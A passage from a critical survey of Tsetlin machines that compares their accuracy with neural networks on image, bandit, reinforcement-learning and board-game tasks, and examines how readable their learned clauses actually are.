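Tsetlin machines have come closest to the results of a modern neural network on photographs of faces. The CelebA dataset contains over 200,000 pictures of celebrities, labelled with 40 attributes such as "smiling". In October 2025, *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* compared a coalesced convolutional Tsetlin machine with ResNet50, a widely used neural network. The Tsetlin machine had 25,000 shared clauses, each covering a patch of 3 × 3 pixels.

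| Model | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | 86.50% | 86.56% |
| ResNet50 | 88.82% | 88.07% |

The F1 score balances the share of a model's positive answers that are right and the share of actual positives that it finds. A gap of 1.5 points is small, but the accuracy figures mean that the Tsetlin machine made about a fifth more errors.

The experiment covered only 7 of CelebA's 40 attributes, on a subset chosen so that each attribute was present about as often as it was absent, which made the task easier than using the full dataset. The researchers acknowledge that their machines are highly sensitive to unbalanced classes, which kept them from using all of CelebA. They also shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail that a neural network might have used. They searched for good settings for the Tsetlin machine but describe only a standard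 set-up for ResNet50.

Shende and colleagues returned to the problem in November 2026, using all 40 attributes in their natural proportions. Even with 80,000 clauses, the ordinary learning rule averaged an F1 score of only 55.2%. Their version, which uses an explicit loss function, reached 63.9% with a loss designed for data where most labels are negative.

The improvement was largest on rare attributes. Only 2.3% of the pictures have the label "bald", and the F1 score for it rose from 30.0% to 57.4%. For "no beard", which applies to 83.4% of the pictures, the score rose from 91.5% to 94.4%. The same loss made calibration slightly worse than under the ordinary rule, so a user who wants to find rare attributes would have to accept slightly less reliable confidence scores.

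The second task has 33 more attributes, some of which may be hard for any model, so the drop from 86.56% to 55.2% can't be attributed to imbalance alone. Shende and colleagues also don't report a neural network's score on that task, so the small gap to ResNet50 is known only for the seven balanced attributes, not for the full dataset.

### Logic gates trained by gradient descent

Logic-gate networks are a useful comparison because their finished form is also pure logic, but gradient descent does the learning. Petersen and colleagues make this possible by letting signals take any value between 0 and 1 during training. For inputs a and b, the main gate types become

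- AND: a × b
- OR: a + b − ab
- XOR: a + b − 2ab.

These formulas give the usual answers when a and b are 0 or 1, and they change smoothly in between, so gradient descent can adjust the weight each gate puts on each type. Suppose a gate has half its weight on AND and half on OR, with inputs 0.8 and 0.5. AND gives 0.4 and OR gives 0.9, so the gate outputs 0.65. If a higher output would reduce the loss, training shifts weight towards OR.

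The last layer of gates has a group of outputs for each class, and the network chooses the class whose group contains the most ones. This is much like the vote in a Tsetlin machine, except that a Tsetlin machine's votes come from clauses, each a single AND of literals, while each output of a logic-gate network depends on several layers of gates.

In 2022, the best differentiable logic gate network scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 with 5.12 million gates, roughly the same as a single convolutional Tsetlin machine. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), Petersen and colleagues raised this to 86.29% with 61 million gates. They arranged gates in small trees that scan the image like the clauses of a convolutional Tsetlin machine, and used OR to combine neighbouring results. They also initialised most gates to pass one input through almost unchanged, which lets the training signal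 reach deeper layers.

That is 3.5 points above the composite of 22 Tsetlin machines. The sizes are hard to compare, because a gate has two inputs and a clause can have dozens of literals. Still, the result suggests that logic itself doesn't hold Tsetlin machines back on CIFAR-10. Having several layers, and a training method that can adjust them together, seems to matter a great deal.

The extra layers make the model harder to read, because unfolding the gates into conditions on the features can produce a very long description. For example, a tree of 15 XOR gates over 16 features outputs 1 when an odd number of the features are true. Written as an OR of ANDs, it needs a term for every combination with an odd number of true features, or 2^15 = 32,768 terms with 16 literals each.

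This tree can be described briefly as "an odd number are true", but a tree whose gates were selected from all 16 types during training usually has no such short description.

### Neural networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ordinary neural networks are much more accurate than both kinds of logic learner. In 2016, Zagoruyko and Komodakis reached about 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *Wide Residual Networks*, training only on that dataset's images. The best Tsetlin composite reaches 82.8%, which means it makes about four times as many errors.

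Training on other images first raises accuracy further. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) trained the Vision Transformer, a network with 632 million parameters, on about 300 million labelled images before adapting it to CIFAR-10, where it scored 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, it scored 94.55%, while Granmo's composite of four machines scored 52.2%. Clause learners have no established equivalent of this initial training for images, so each machine has to learn from the labelled examples for its own task.

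ImageNet is the standard test for larger images, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The Vision Transformer scored 88.55% on it. Granmo and colleagues named ImageNet as a future goal when they introduced the convolutional machine in 2019, but no clause learner appears to have a published result on the full dataset.

The results on CIFAR-100 suggest that ImageNet would be difficult. The composite's accuracy fell from 75.1% on CIFAR-10 to 52.2% on CIFAR-100, even though Granmo gave each specialist eight times as many clauses per class for CIFAR-100. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, so 22 specialists with 64,000 clauses per class would need 1.4 billion clauses in total. Its images are also much larger. At the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, a clause with a 5 × 5 patch would have to be checked at 48,400 positions, compared with 784 on CIFAR-10. Sharing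 clauses between classes would reduce the number of clauses but not the number of positions.

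## Experiments on games, bandits and reinforcement learning

A classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answer, but a learner that has to act gets feedback only on the actions it takes. A website that recommends a film gets feedback on whether the user liked it, but none on the films it left out. The learner's choices therefore determine its data, and if it drops an action after a few unlucky tries, it collects no further evidence that could correct the mistake. To avoid this, it has to explore by sometimes taking an action that looks worse, to collect more data on it.

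### Contextual bandits

The simplest problem of this kind is the contextual bandit. In each round, the learner sees a description of the situation (the context), picks one of several actions and receives a reward for that action only. Its choice does not affect the next context. A single Tsetlin automaton can handle bandits without a context. In *Tsetlin Machine for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems*, Seraj, Sharma and Granmo (2022) use whole Tsetlin machines for contextual bandits.

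Each action has its own Tsetlin machine, trained only on the rounds in which the learner took that action. The label is 1 if the action brought a reward and 0 if it didn't. The positive clauses therefore describe situations in which the action brings a reward, and the votes give an estimate of the chance of a reward.

Seraj and colleagues try two ways of exploring. Epsilon-greedy takes a random action with a small fixed probability and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Thompson sampling explores an action more when there is less evidence about it.

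1. It draws a random sample of the action's past rounds, with replacement, so some rounds appear twice and others not at all.
2. It trains a new machine on that sample.
3. It uses the new machine to estimate the chance of a reward in the current context.

The learner then takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it has tried an action three times and received one reward. If we ignore the context, the sample has a 30% chance (8/27) of containing no rewards and a 26% chance (7/27) of containing two or three. The estimate therefore varies widely, so the action sometimes gets another try. After 300 tries and 100 rewards, almost every sample gives an estimate near one third. But if an action failed on all of its first tries, every sample contains only failures, and nothing in the published procedure prompts the learner to try it again.

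The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With MNIST's ten digits as actions, 1,000 rounds require training 10,000 new machines, and Seraj and colleagues give each one 5,000 clauses.

Seven of the nine test problems are classification datasets, including MNIST, noisy XOR and iris flower measurements, with the classes as actions and a reward of 1 for the correct class. The other two simulate recommending films and news articles. Most users have rated only some of the films, so the researchers computed all the ratings with a standard factorisation method and rewarded only the top-rated film. They took the context features from the same factorisation, which probably makes the simulated tastes much more regular than real ones.

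The Tsetlin machine with Thompson sampling obtained more reward, averaged over ten runs, than every other method on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, which concerns types of forest cover, a method that assumes a linear relation between context and reward did better. The results are shown as curves without error bars, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

The comparison with neural networks is also uneven, because the neural network explored only by epsilon-greedy. It is fairer to compare it with the Tsetlin machine that used epsilon-greedy, which Seraj and colleagues describe only as competitive. The decision trees did use Thompson sampling, and the Tsetlin machine beat them on all nine datasets. These results are reasonable evidence that clauses do better than single trees on small bandit problems, but much weaker evidence that they do better than neural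 networks.

Seraj and colleagues also print a formula for each action and suggest that a reader can find the chosen action by plugging in the feature values. But the iris formulas can never single out action 2 or action 3. The formula for action 1 is "x3 or x10 or x14 or x15". The formula for action 2 is true whenever x14 is false, and the one for action 3 is true whenever x10 is false. So if the first formula is false, both of the others are true. Seraj and colleagues acknowledge in brackets that the choice depends on the vote sums, which the printed formulas leave out.

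### Finding a path through a grid

In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the next situation, and the reward may come long after the action that earned it. A common approach is to learn Q(S, A), the total future reward to expect after taking action A in situation S. The SARSA algorithm updates this estimate after every step:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × [R + Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)],

where R is the reward, S′ and A′ are the next situation and action, and α is the learning rate. The update moves one estimate towards another, and the early estimates are arbitrary, so the learner must be able to forget what it first learned.

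*Explainable Reinforcement Learning with the Tsetlin Machine* (Gorji, Granmo and Wiering, 2021) began this line of work, and *Off-policy and on-policy reinforcement learning with the Tsetlin machine* (Gorji and Granmo, 2023) extended it. Both papers use a regression Tsetlin machine, which outputs a number instead of a class. It has no negative clauses, and the number of clauses that fire sets the output on a fixed scale. Clauses get Type I feedback when the output is too low and Type II feedback when it is too high.

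The standard design uses automata with many states, so a few wrong labels have little effect. This helps in classification, but in these experiments it made the automata slow to correct worthless early estimates. Gorji and Granmo found that 128 states per action delayed learning by several orders of magnitude, so they used between 4 and 16.

The other problem is that the output moves in steps. On a scale from −30 to 10 with T = 400, each clause is worth 0.1, so an update of 0.03 would have no effect. Gorji and Granmo instead make the smallest possible change with a probability that makes the average change equal the intended update, in this case 0.1 with probability 0.3. They chose the ends of the scale by hand for each problem, which requires knowing roughly how good and how bad the results can get.

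Their largest test is a 10 × 10 grid with internal walls. Every step gives a reward of −1, so the best policy is the shortest path to the goal. The machine needed about 4,000 episodes to settle on that path. A five-step version, which adds up the rewards of five consecutive actions before using an estimate of later rewards, needed about 250.

Gorji and Granmo compared the Tsetlin machine with a neural network that had two hidden layers of five units each. At its fastest setting, the network found the path in under 200 episodes but was unstable. In the abstract, they say that the Tsetlin machine can outperform comparable neural networks, but in the results section they report only that the five-step version caught up with this very small network. They note that a larger network might do much better.

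The task is also so small that a table of at most 400 numbers, one for each pair of cell and action on the 10 × 10 grid, could store every value exactly. The largest machine had 8,000 clauses and 384,000 automata. Still, the experiment shows that a Tsetlin machine can learn from its own changing estimates, which was not obvious beforehand.

For two smaller grids, Gorji and Granmo drew a map with the number of firing clauses in each cell and arrows towards the best neighbour. The map makes the policy easy to see, but its readability depends little on the clauses, because anyone could draw the same map from a neural network's values.

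### CartPole and Pong

CartPole is a standard beginner's problem in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with the Regression Tsetlin Machine* (Varma, 2022), a master's thesis that Granmo co-supervised, turned the problem's four measurements into 32 true/false features. The best machines, with 1,000 weighted clauses, succeeded in 20% of episodes, where success meant keeping the pole up for more than 195 steps. Neither the Tsetlin machines nor the neural network learned MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

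Varma also found the machines hard to read, because the values needed so many clauses that the reasons for an action stayed obscure. The machines took longer to compute than the neural network.

A year later, Drøsdal and Grimsmo reported in *The Potential and Limitations of the Tsetlin Machine in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a Tsetlin machine had solved CartPole but not the video game Pong, although it won some of its Pong test games. CartPole is an easy task. In *Comparison of Reinforcement Learning algorithms applied to the Cart Pole problem* (2018), a linear method found the best policy in 19 episodes. Neural networks had learned to play Pong and dozens of other Atari games from the screen by 2015.

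Tsetlin machines have been tested only on small control tasks, and nothing larger seems to have appeared since 2023. Thambawita and colleagues list no model type for control in their November 2026 library. No experiment supports the claim that clause learners could steer a robot or a vehicle.

### Judging positions in board games

Results on board games look much better, but most of them come from supervised learning. The machine is trained on positions from finished games, each labelled with the eventual winner or a good move, and its own choices have no consequences. Granmo's five benchmarks in 2018 included a dataset on board-game planning, and Otterlei and Reiersøl trained a machine on solved chess endings in *Playing endgame chess with the Tsetlin Machine* (2020).

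The most detailed study concerns Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides. *Logic-based AI for Interpretable Board Game Winner Prediction with Tsetlin Machine* (Giri, Granmo and colleagues, 2022) used 287,794 positions from games that an existing Hex program played against itself on a 6 × 6 board. Each of the 36 cells has one feature for a black stone and one for a white stone.

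| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine, 10,000 clauses | 92.1% |
| Neural network | 90.7% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 88.9% |
| Single decision tree | 87.1% |
| Always answering "Black wins" | 61% |

The neural network had five layers with sigmoid activations, a dated choice that makes deep networks harder to train. Strong Hex programs use convolutional networks, which take account of which cells are neighbours. The win over this network is therefore modest, and the 6 × 6 board is much smaller than the 11 × 11 board used in competitions.

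Accuracy hardly changed with the number of moves played, which Giri and colleagues take as a sign that the machine judges early positions well. But only 36 × 35 = 1,260 positions are possible after two moves, so the machine may well have seen most of those test positions during training.

One clause from Giri and colleagues has 13 literals. Two require black stones on particular cells, and the other 11 require the absence of particular stones. Giri and colleagues explain the clause as a bridge, in which two stones have two empty cells between them, so if the opponent takes one cell, the player connects through the other. But the clause forbids a white stone on only one of the linking cells, so it can match a position where White already holds the other and can cut the bridge with the next move. The paper's short explanation is therefore wrong for some positions. Anyone with the clause and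 a board can check this, which is an advantage over a neural network.

Predicting the winner of a game is a different skill from playing it well. *Playing the game of Hex with the Tsetlin Machine and tree search* (Simonsen and Haddeland, 2020) describes a machine that predicted winners from Hex positions with about 91% accuracy but played imperfectly on its own. Its games averaged about 35.5 stones on a 36-cell board. Adding a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves, cut the average to about 20 and made its play much stronger.

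In *TsetlinGo*, Magelssen and Storebø (2020) raised accuracy on a 9 × 9 Go board to about 95%, but higher accuracy again did not go with stronger play. They suspect that the machine needs training data from its own games, because its moves lead to positions that the original data don't contain.

### Tracking what an instruction refers to

According to the abstract of the GraphTM paper, this graph-based machine beats "other reinforcement learning methods" by up to 20.6 points. In the task behind this claim, the model is given a row of five pictures and a series of instructions such as "Delete the first image. Bring it back in last place." It has to predict which picture ends up in a given position, which involves no control. The language makes the task difficult, since people worded three basic actions in more than 9,000 ways and used phrases like "undo that".

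| Model | Three instructions | Five instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GraphTM | 64.14% | 57.92% |
| REINFORCE | 68.5% | 37.3% |
| Randomised beam search | 65.8% | 37.1% |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 62.6% | 32.2% |

The GraphTM scores clearly higher than the three other models on five instructions, but lower than two of them on three instructions. Granmo and colleagues copied the other models' scores from an earlier paper and ran the GraphTM on a modified version of the dataset, so the models may not have been tested on the same task.

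The GraphTM and the other models may also have received different inputs. In the GraphTM's graph, the nodes hold the row of pictures before and after each action. If these include the intermediate rows, the GraphTM was given information that the other models had to infer. Its scores are consistent with this. If errors at each step were independent, 64% on three instructions would imply roughly 48% on five, but the GraphTM scored 58%. It can't simply have read off the final row, or its scores would be near 100%.

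Even a fair win would be little evidence of how well the GraphTM handles control. REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning method, but here it trained a model that interprets language. The GraphTM learned from labelled outcomes and did not choose actions, explore or change what it would see next, so the experiment belongs with the text classification results.

### Other readable policies

A policy, or rule for choosing actions, can be readable without being made of clauses. A table of values is enough for a small grid, but it becomes impractically large as the number of situations grows. A linear rule can balance a pole using a few weights that a reader can inspect, but it can't express combinations of conditions unless a designer supplies them as features.

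In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama train a neural policy and fit a decision tree to its choices. They then let the tree act, record what the neural policy would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and train the tree again on those choices. This deals with the problem Magelssen and Storebø had, because the training data come to include situations caused by the tree's own mistakes. The trees matched the neural policies on CartPole and a version of Pong, and the researchers proved properties such as stability for CartPole.

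Distillation requires training a neural network first, and the tree copies the network's faults along with its skill. The Pong tree also worked from features such as the ball's position instead of the screen image, and a tree for a harder game could grow too large to read. But the finished tree is the whole policy, so readers don't have to trust a separate explanation of it.

A Tsetlin machine can learn by trial and error without a neural network, but so far it loses most of a neural network's performance. Distilling a neural policy into clauses would suit Tsetlin machines better, because it turns control into classification, which they do well. Drøsdal and Grimsmo did something similar by training a machine on the actions of expert players in CartPole. Nobody seems to have tried distillation on a harder task or compared the clauses with a distilled decision tree.

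## What the clauses of trained machines look like

Tsetlin machine developers promise that people can see why a machine gives its answer. CAIR's web page *Tsetlin Machine*, from Granmo's research centre at the University of Agder, describes both the learned model and the learning process as easy to follow and explain. Test scores only measure how often a machine is right, but one way to check the claim is to read the clauses of trained machines.

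Reading a machine's clauses can reveal mistakes that don't show up in its accuracy, as with the Hex clause whose "bridge" the opponent could already have cut. But the clauses printed in a paper are usually a few that the researchers picked, and they may not be typical of the thousands of others.

### The size of published machines

The first three machines in this table come from the library comparison by Thambawita and colleagues. The last is the face-recognition machine from *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*.

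| Machine | Clauses | Literals per clause | Clauses that fire on one input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy XOR | 20 | 2 | about 5 (calculated) | 100% |
| MNIST, 2,000 clauses per class | 20,000 | about 40 (from a similar machine) | 500 or more (estimated) | 97.90% |
| IMDb, 10,000 possible literals | 20,000 | not reported | not reported | 88.29% |
| CelebA, seven attributes | 25,000 | not reported | not reported | 86.50% |

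Readers need the missing numbers to judge how hard a machine is to follow. The XOR figure assumes that the 20 clauses divide evenly among the four patterns, so that five match each input.

For MNIST, the voting target T gives a rough estimate of how many clauses fire on each image. Gorji and colleagues describe T as encouraging up to T clauses to fire on each input. Here T is 50, and feedback pushes the vote sum for the correct digit towards 50 and those for the nine wrong digits towards −50. If all ten sums reach their targets, at least 500 clauses fire on every image. At ten seconds a clause, reading the 500 behind a single decision would take about 83 minutes, and ten seconds is optimistic for a clause with 40 literals.

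The figure of 40 comes from Abeyrathna and colleagues, who trained similar machines with a much higher T. Their machine with 250 clauses per class averaged 4.0 literals per clause and scored 97.04%, while the one with 8,000 clauses per class averaged 47.7 literals and scored 98.32%. The larger machine therefore contains about 380 times as many literals, for a gain of 1.3 points. The smaller one is probably the better choice for anyone who wants to read the model.

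### Clauses in words

Short clauses are easy to read. "x0 and not x1" means that the first feature is true and the second is false. In a breast cancer model, the condition "worst_perimeter>=105.9" means that a perimeter measurement based on the largest values in the tissue sample is at least 105.9. A doctor can ask whether that threshold is sensible.

The clause "apple and not orange and not more" votes for the company. "Orange" is obviously connected with fruit, but "more" isn't. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that each clause contains several randomly placed literals, which they say do not affect the classification. That can't be strictly true, because every literal in an AND has to be true for the clause to fire. A stray "not year" would stop a clause from firing on any sentence that contains "year".

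Many text clauses consist mostly of negations. Yadav and colleagues gave their machine the sentence "former apple ceo, steve jobs, holding a white iphone 4", and it correctly took "apple" to mean the company. Their charts for this sentence show only negated literals, and the most frequent include "not tree", "not fruit" and "not cherries". By this explanation, the text is about the company because it does not mention trees, fruit or cherries, whereas a person would point to "ceo" and "iphone".

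Sharma and colleagues give a similar example from a film review, "A waste of fearless purity in the acting craft", where the word "waste" shows that the reviewer disapproves. Their machine with dropped clauses correctly classified the review as unfavourable. Its most frequent literals included "not witty", "not graceful", "not terrific", "not honest" and "not cool", which are all true of the review but also of "I loved every minute of it" and nearly any other short sentence.

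The standard machine misclassified this review, and Sharma and colleagues say its literals "do not make sense". They chose the example from reviews that only the new version classified correctly, so it can't show how often either machine's clauses make sense.

Clauses accumulate negated literals because of the learning rule. A clause keeps its literals as long as it fires on enough examples of its class. Adding "not cherries" barely reduces the number of examples a clause fires on, whereas adding "cherries" would make it fire on almost none. Type I feedback does not remove a literal merely because it is uninformative.

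Gao and colleagues recently forbade negated literals while learning keywords, but their final classifier still uses negations.

Stacking machines makes the problem worse. In *Multi-Layer Tsetlin Machine*, Tarasyuk, Gorbenko and colleagues (2025) fed the clause outputs of one machine into a second, which raised accuracy on MNIST from 96.58% to 97.42%. A second-layer clause that votes for the digit 0 mostly lists first-layer clauses that must not fire, including those that vote for the other nine digits, and contains none of the first-layer clauses that vote for 0. In effect, it votes for 0 because the image matches none of the learned patterns for 1 to 9, each of which is an AND of many pixels.

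### Limiting the length of clauses

Under the clause-size budget of Abeyrathna and colleagues, a clause drops literals once it has more than a set number. They take the highest accuracy reached in each of five runs and report the lowest of the five. The numbers in brackets are average literals per clause.

| Dataset | No budget | Budget of 4 | Budget of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC Sports articles | 94.14% (44.1) | 98.65% (1.7) | 98.2% (2.6) |
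| TREC questions | 85.8% (96.2) | 92.4% (1.1) | 93.2% (1.1) |
| IMDb reviews | 84.23% (27.0) | 81.28% (1.3) | 85.67% (2.8) |
| MNIST, flat | 98.32% (47.7) | 98.34% (3.0) | 98.38% (19.9) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.28% (40.3) | 95.93% (5.8) | 99.29% (23.5) |
| Hex positions | 81.43% (13.8) | 77.79% (3.0) | 81.60% (9.3) |

A budget of 32 keeps or improves accuracy on all six datasets. The gain on BBC Sports, from 94.14% to 98.65%, amounts to only ten articles if the test set has 222, a size consistent with both scores.

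The average clause is often far shorter than the budget allows. On TREC, even a budget of 64 literals cuts the average from 96.2 literals to 1.2. The high average without a budget probably comes from a minority of very long clauses, while most clauses were already short.

The TREC clauses average 1.1 literals, so most of them test for one word or its absence, and a vote among single literals is a linear model. Such a model is easy to read, but the ANDs contribute almost nothing to it. An ordinary linear model with the same words as features would be the natural comparison and might do just as well.

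Other tasks need longer clauses. A Hex clause must describe several stones, and a convolutional clause must describe a pattern and its position. Abeyrathna and colleagues prove that a machine limited to one literal per clause can't reliably learn XOR, because each half of XOR needs two literals.

If the budget is too tight, clauses can get longer. On MNIST, a convolutional Tsetlin machine with a budget of one literal scored only 40.94%, and its clauses averaged 18.6 literals. This happens because the budget restricts Type I feedback but not Type II. Clauses that are too short keep firing on the wrong images, so Type II feedback keeps adding literals to stop them.

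Abeyrathna and colleagues conclude that the budget makes clauses more interpretable. They print some football clauses from BBC Sports with two or three literals, and these are easier to read than the much longer clauses, full of negations, printed beside them. They also had a person check clauses for recognising the digits 0 and 1, but this check gives much weaker evidence that the budget improves interpretability.

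| Maximum literals per clause | Recognisable clauses that vote for a group | Recognisable clauses that vote against it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 84.9% | 32.2% |
| 800 | 85.5% | 33.0% |
| 1,200 | 88.8% | 39.1% |
| 1,568 (no limit) | 86.5% | 33.6% |

Only the loosest limit did better than no limit, and the difference is within the variation between runs. The last column shows the more important result, which is that clauses voting against a class were recognisable only about a third of the time, although they make up half of most machines.

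### Importance scores

Since nobody can read thousands of clauses one by one, researchers summarise them. Blakely and Granmo proposed two scores in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*. The global score measures how much a literal matters to a class overall:

global score = (number of positive clauses that include the literal) / (number of clauses).

The local score measures how much it matters to one decision:

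local score = number of positive clauses that include the literal and fire on this input.

The score of a number encoded as several thresholds is the sum of the scores of all its thresholds. Both scores need only counting, so a user can watch them change during training. SHAP and similar methods have to run the model many times.

In the loan model, an applicant with a stable income, no past default and high debt is approved because the clause "I and not D" fires. The local scores are 1 for stable income, 1 for having no past default and 0 for debt. If the same applicant had a past default, the scores for the refusal would be 1 for the default and 0 for debt, so they would leave out debt just as the firing clauses do.

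Counting literals separately also loses the information about which literals are joined by AND. In noisy XOR, the two clauses for class 1 together contain each of the four relevant literals once, and so do the two for class 0. The two classes therefore have identical global scores even though they are opposites, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone what the machine had learned.

The same loss can occur with real data. For an expensive neighbourhood near Berkeley, California, the local score ranked latitude far above longitude. Blakely and Granmo suggest that the latitude indicates the Bay Area, but Stockton, a much cheaper city inland, has nearly the same latitude. A clause could distinguish the two places by combining latitude with longitude or income, but the score would not show that combination.

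How often a literal appears also differs from how much it affects the answer. In a model of credit card fraud, "time from first transaction" was among the most important features by the global score. A second measure, which finds the range of values that clauses refer to, gave the feature's entire range for both fraud and normal transactions. Blakely and Granmo conclude that no value of this feature favours either answer, so it is unclear in what sense the feature is important. As printed, the two scores also ignore clause weights, although the experiments used a machine with weighted clauses.

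Blakely and Granmo tested the global score by comparing it with SHAP on breast cancer data, and nearly all of the top ten features were the same. But they applied SHAP to XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, rather than to the Tsetlin machine. The Tsetlin machine was 95.19% accurate and XGBoost 95.45%. The overlap suggests that the two models use similar features, but it can't confirm that the score describes the Tsetlin machine correctly.

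### Drawing clauses as images

A clause over pixels can make sense when drawn as a picture, though it is unreadable as a list. Tarasyuk and colleagues draw each clause of a flat MNIST machine with one colour for pixels that must belong to the pen stroke, another for pixels that must not, and white for pixels the clause ignores. The pictures show the effect of the specificity s. At s = 1,000, each clause for the digit 0 is a narrow template that fits few examples. As s decreases, the templates get broader, until some also match other digits.

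Convolutional clauses are harder to draw because each one covers a small patch and can match in many places. The method published in October 2025 explains one decision as follows.

1. It takes every clause with a positive weight for the class and finds all the patches in the image that the clause matches.
2. It turns the clause's literals back into pixel values and places them at each matching patch.
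3. It multiplies them by the clause's weight.
4. It adds everything up, with plain literals counting as positive and negated literals as negative, and colours the result red and blue.

The researchers combine the clauses because they think a prediction can't be explained from individual clauses without considering how they interact. This is a significant concession, since the method's appeal is that each rule can be read separately.

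A clause matches a patch only if all its literals are true there, so every pixel the method draws in red is bright in the image, and every pixel it draws in blue is dark. Any collection of firing clauses would therefore redraw parts of the digit, including clauses that vote for the wrong answer. This means a picture for a 3 that resembles a 3 is no evidence that the machine learned the right things. The useful information is in which parts of the image are missing or faint in the picture.

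The picture also differs from the vote. It leaves out all clauses that vote against the class. It adds a clause's literals once for every patch the clause matches, even though the clause votes only once, so a clause that matches plain background could dominate the picture. The method also scales positive and negative values separately, which hides how strong the plain literals are compared with the negated ones.

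Drawing a whole class takes a further step, because no single image shows where each clause matches. During training, the software counts how often each clause matches at each position. It then draws the clause at every position its literals allow, giving more weight to the positions where it matched most often. The researchers call the result an approximation and consider an exact picture of a class impossible.

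Class pictures can still help find problems. On CelebA, the pictures for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" are very similar, which suggests that the machine uses much the same clauses for both. An auditor might want to investigate this.

### Heat maps and post-hoc explanations

A separate procedure produces these scores and pictures after training to explain a decision. This makes them close to post-hoc explanations, which Tsetlin machines were supposed to make unnecessary.

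Defenders such as Zhang and colleagues reply that explanations of neural networks are approximations with no guarantee of matching the model, whereas a Tsetlin machine's clauses are the model. LIME estimates how a model behaves near one case without examining its internals. A clause heat map adds up the parts of the model that contributed to the decision, without random sampling, and readers can check the result against the clauses. The vote sum is exact, so a complete list of firing clauses and their weights accounts for every vote.

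Being able to recalculate the decision exactly is an advantage of the list of clauses but not of the heat map, which drops the negative clauses and the ANDs. Exactness alone does not set clauses apart from neural networks, whose output is usually also an exact sum, over the units in the last layer. The difference is that a person can check the condition in a clause, while a unit in a network generally has no such condition to check. The argument for clauses therefore depends on people reading them, and people use heat maps when there are too many clauses to read.

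Counting literals can produce different explanations for two machines that always vote the same way, a problem that SHAP avoids. Suppose one machine has the clause "iphone", and another has "iphone and launch" and "iphone and not launch" instead. Exactly one of the two longer clauses fires whenever "iphone" is present, so both machines cast the same vote on every text. But for a text with both words, only the second machine's local scores include "launch" as a reason. Exact Shapley values would be the same for both machines because they depend only on a model's outputs. Gorji and colleagues found that machines do split clauses like this when s is too high.

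Defenders can also point out that people can edit clauses. Removing a clause changes the vote sum by exactly its weight, and only on the inputs where it fires. No comparable edit to a neural network has such predictable effects.

Even so, an edit can have surprising results. Suppose a bank wants past defaults to matter less and deletes "not D" from "I and not D" in the loan model. The clause becomes "I" and now also fires for applicants with a past default. This changes the decision in one row of the table, where the applicant with a stable income, a past default and high debt goes from −1 to 0 and gets the loan. The bank can see this at once in a table of eight rows, but with 20,000 clauses it would need a solver or a large set of test cases to find out which decisions had changed.

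A clause heat map is a post-hoc summary, but readers can fall back on the clauses themselves, which is a better fallback than most such summaries offer. The map is best treated as a guide to which clauses to read, and as an explanation only after someone has read them.

### Features that mean nothing to a reader

A clause can be no easier to read than its features. Words are the easiest, except for keywords that a language model has added. A condition on a single pixel means nothing to a reader until somebody draws the clause as an image. Gradient histograms are harder to read, because each condition concerns the strength of edges in one direction within a small region. A composite mixes such conditions with others on colour levels and brightness thresholds.

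The fraud data omits the names of all features except the time and the amount, for confidentiality. Blakely and Granmo acknowledge that they can't interpret the unnamed features. A customer or an outside auditor would have the same problem, though the bank that owns the data would not.

The GraphTM, which passes messages through a graph, adds another layer of encoding. It stores words, pixels and messages as hypervectors, long lists of bits in which each symbol switches on a few positions. To read a clause, software compares it with each known symbol's pattern and lists the symbols the clause contains. This works well if the patterns are distinct, but two symbols can share positions.

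Granmo and colleagues suspect that such collisions occurred in one experiment, where 2,000 clauses did worse than 1,000. If a collision can cause the machine to register the wrong message, it may also cause a person to misread which message a clause requires.

### Whether repeated runs give the same clauses

Training starts from random states and uses random feedback, so two runs on the same data can end with different clauses. This hardly matters on noisy XOR, where only four short clauses fit the data well, but larger problems allow many more solutions.

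Over five runs, the accuracy of the machines that Thambawita and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of 0.12 points on MNIST and 0.93 on IMDb. Despite their similar accuracy, these machines may have used different rules, and the comparison does not include a count of the clauses they had in common.

The best direct evidence comes from the word-sense study. To separate meaningful literals from random ones, Yadav and colleagues trained the machine five times and added up how often each literal appeared in the firing clauses. The counts for literals such as "not fruit" rose with each run, while those for random literals stayed low. So the main literals seem to recur across runs, but much of any single clause does not. Pooling the runs gives a more reliable list of words, but that list describes five machines, and a user gets a decision from only one of them.

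The solver-based comparison by Przybysz and colleagues does not settle the question either, because it compares the answers of two machines. The two "iphone" machines would pass it even though their clauses differ.

A lender can avoid the problem by using one trained machine for every applicant, but only until the machine is retrained. Some applicants could then get the same decision with a different reason, even if neither they nor the lending policy has changed.

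## Experiments with people reading rules

Nearly everyone who has judged whether a Tsetlin machine's clauses make sense also builds Tsetlin machines. Sharma and colleagues base their case for readability on the claim that people are "particularly good at understanding flat and short logical AND-rules", citing a 1991 psychology paper. Abeyrathna and colleagues write that people can take in their shortened clauses at a glance. In *A Comparison Between Tsetlin Machines and Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a study of recommendation systems, the researchers interpreted the clauses themselves and concluded that one class's clauses target young mothers buying things for their children. That interpretation may be correct, but no independent readers checked it.

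Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring what outside readers can do with a Tsetlin machine's clauses. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments on other models, most of them very small.

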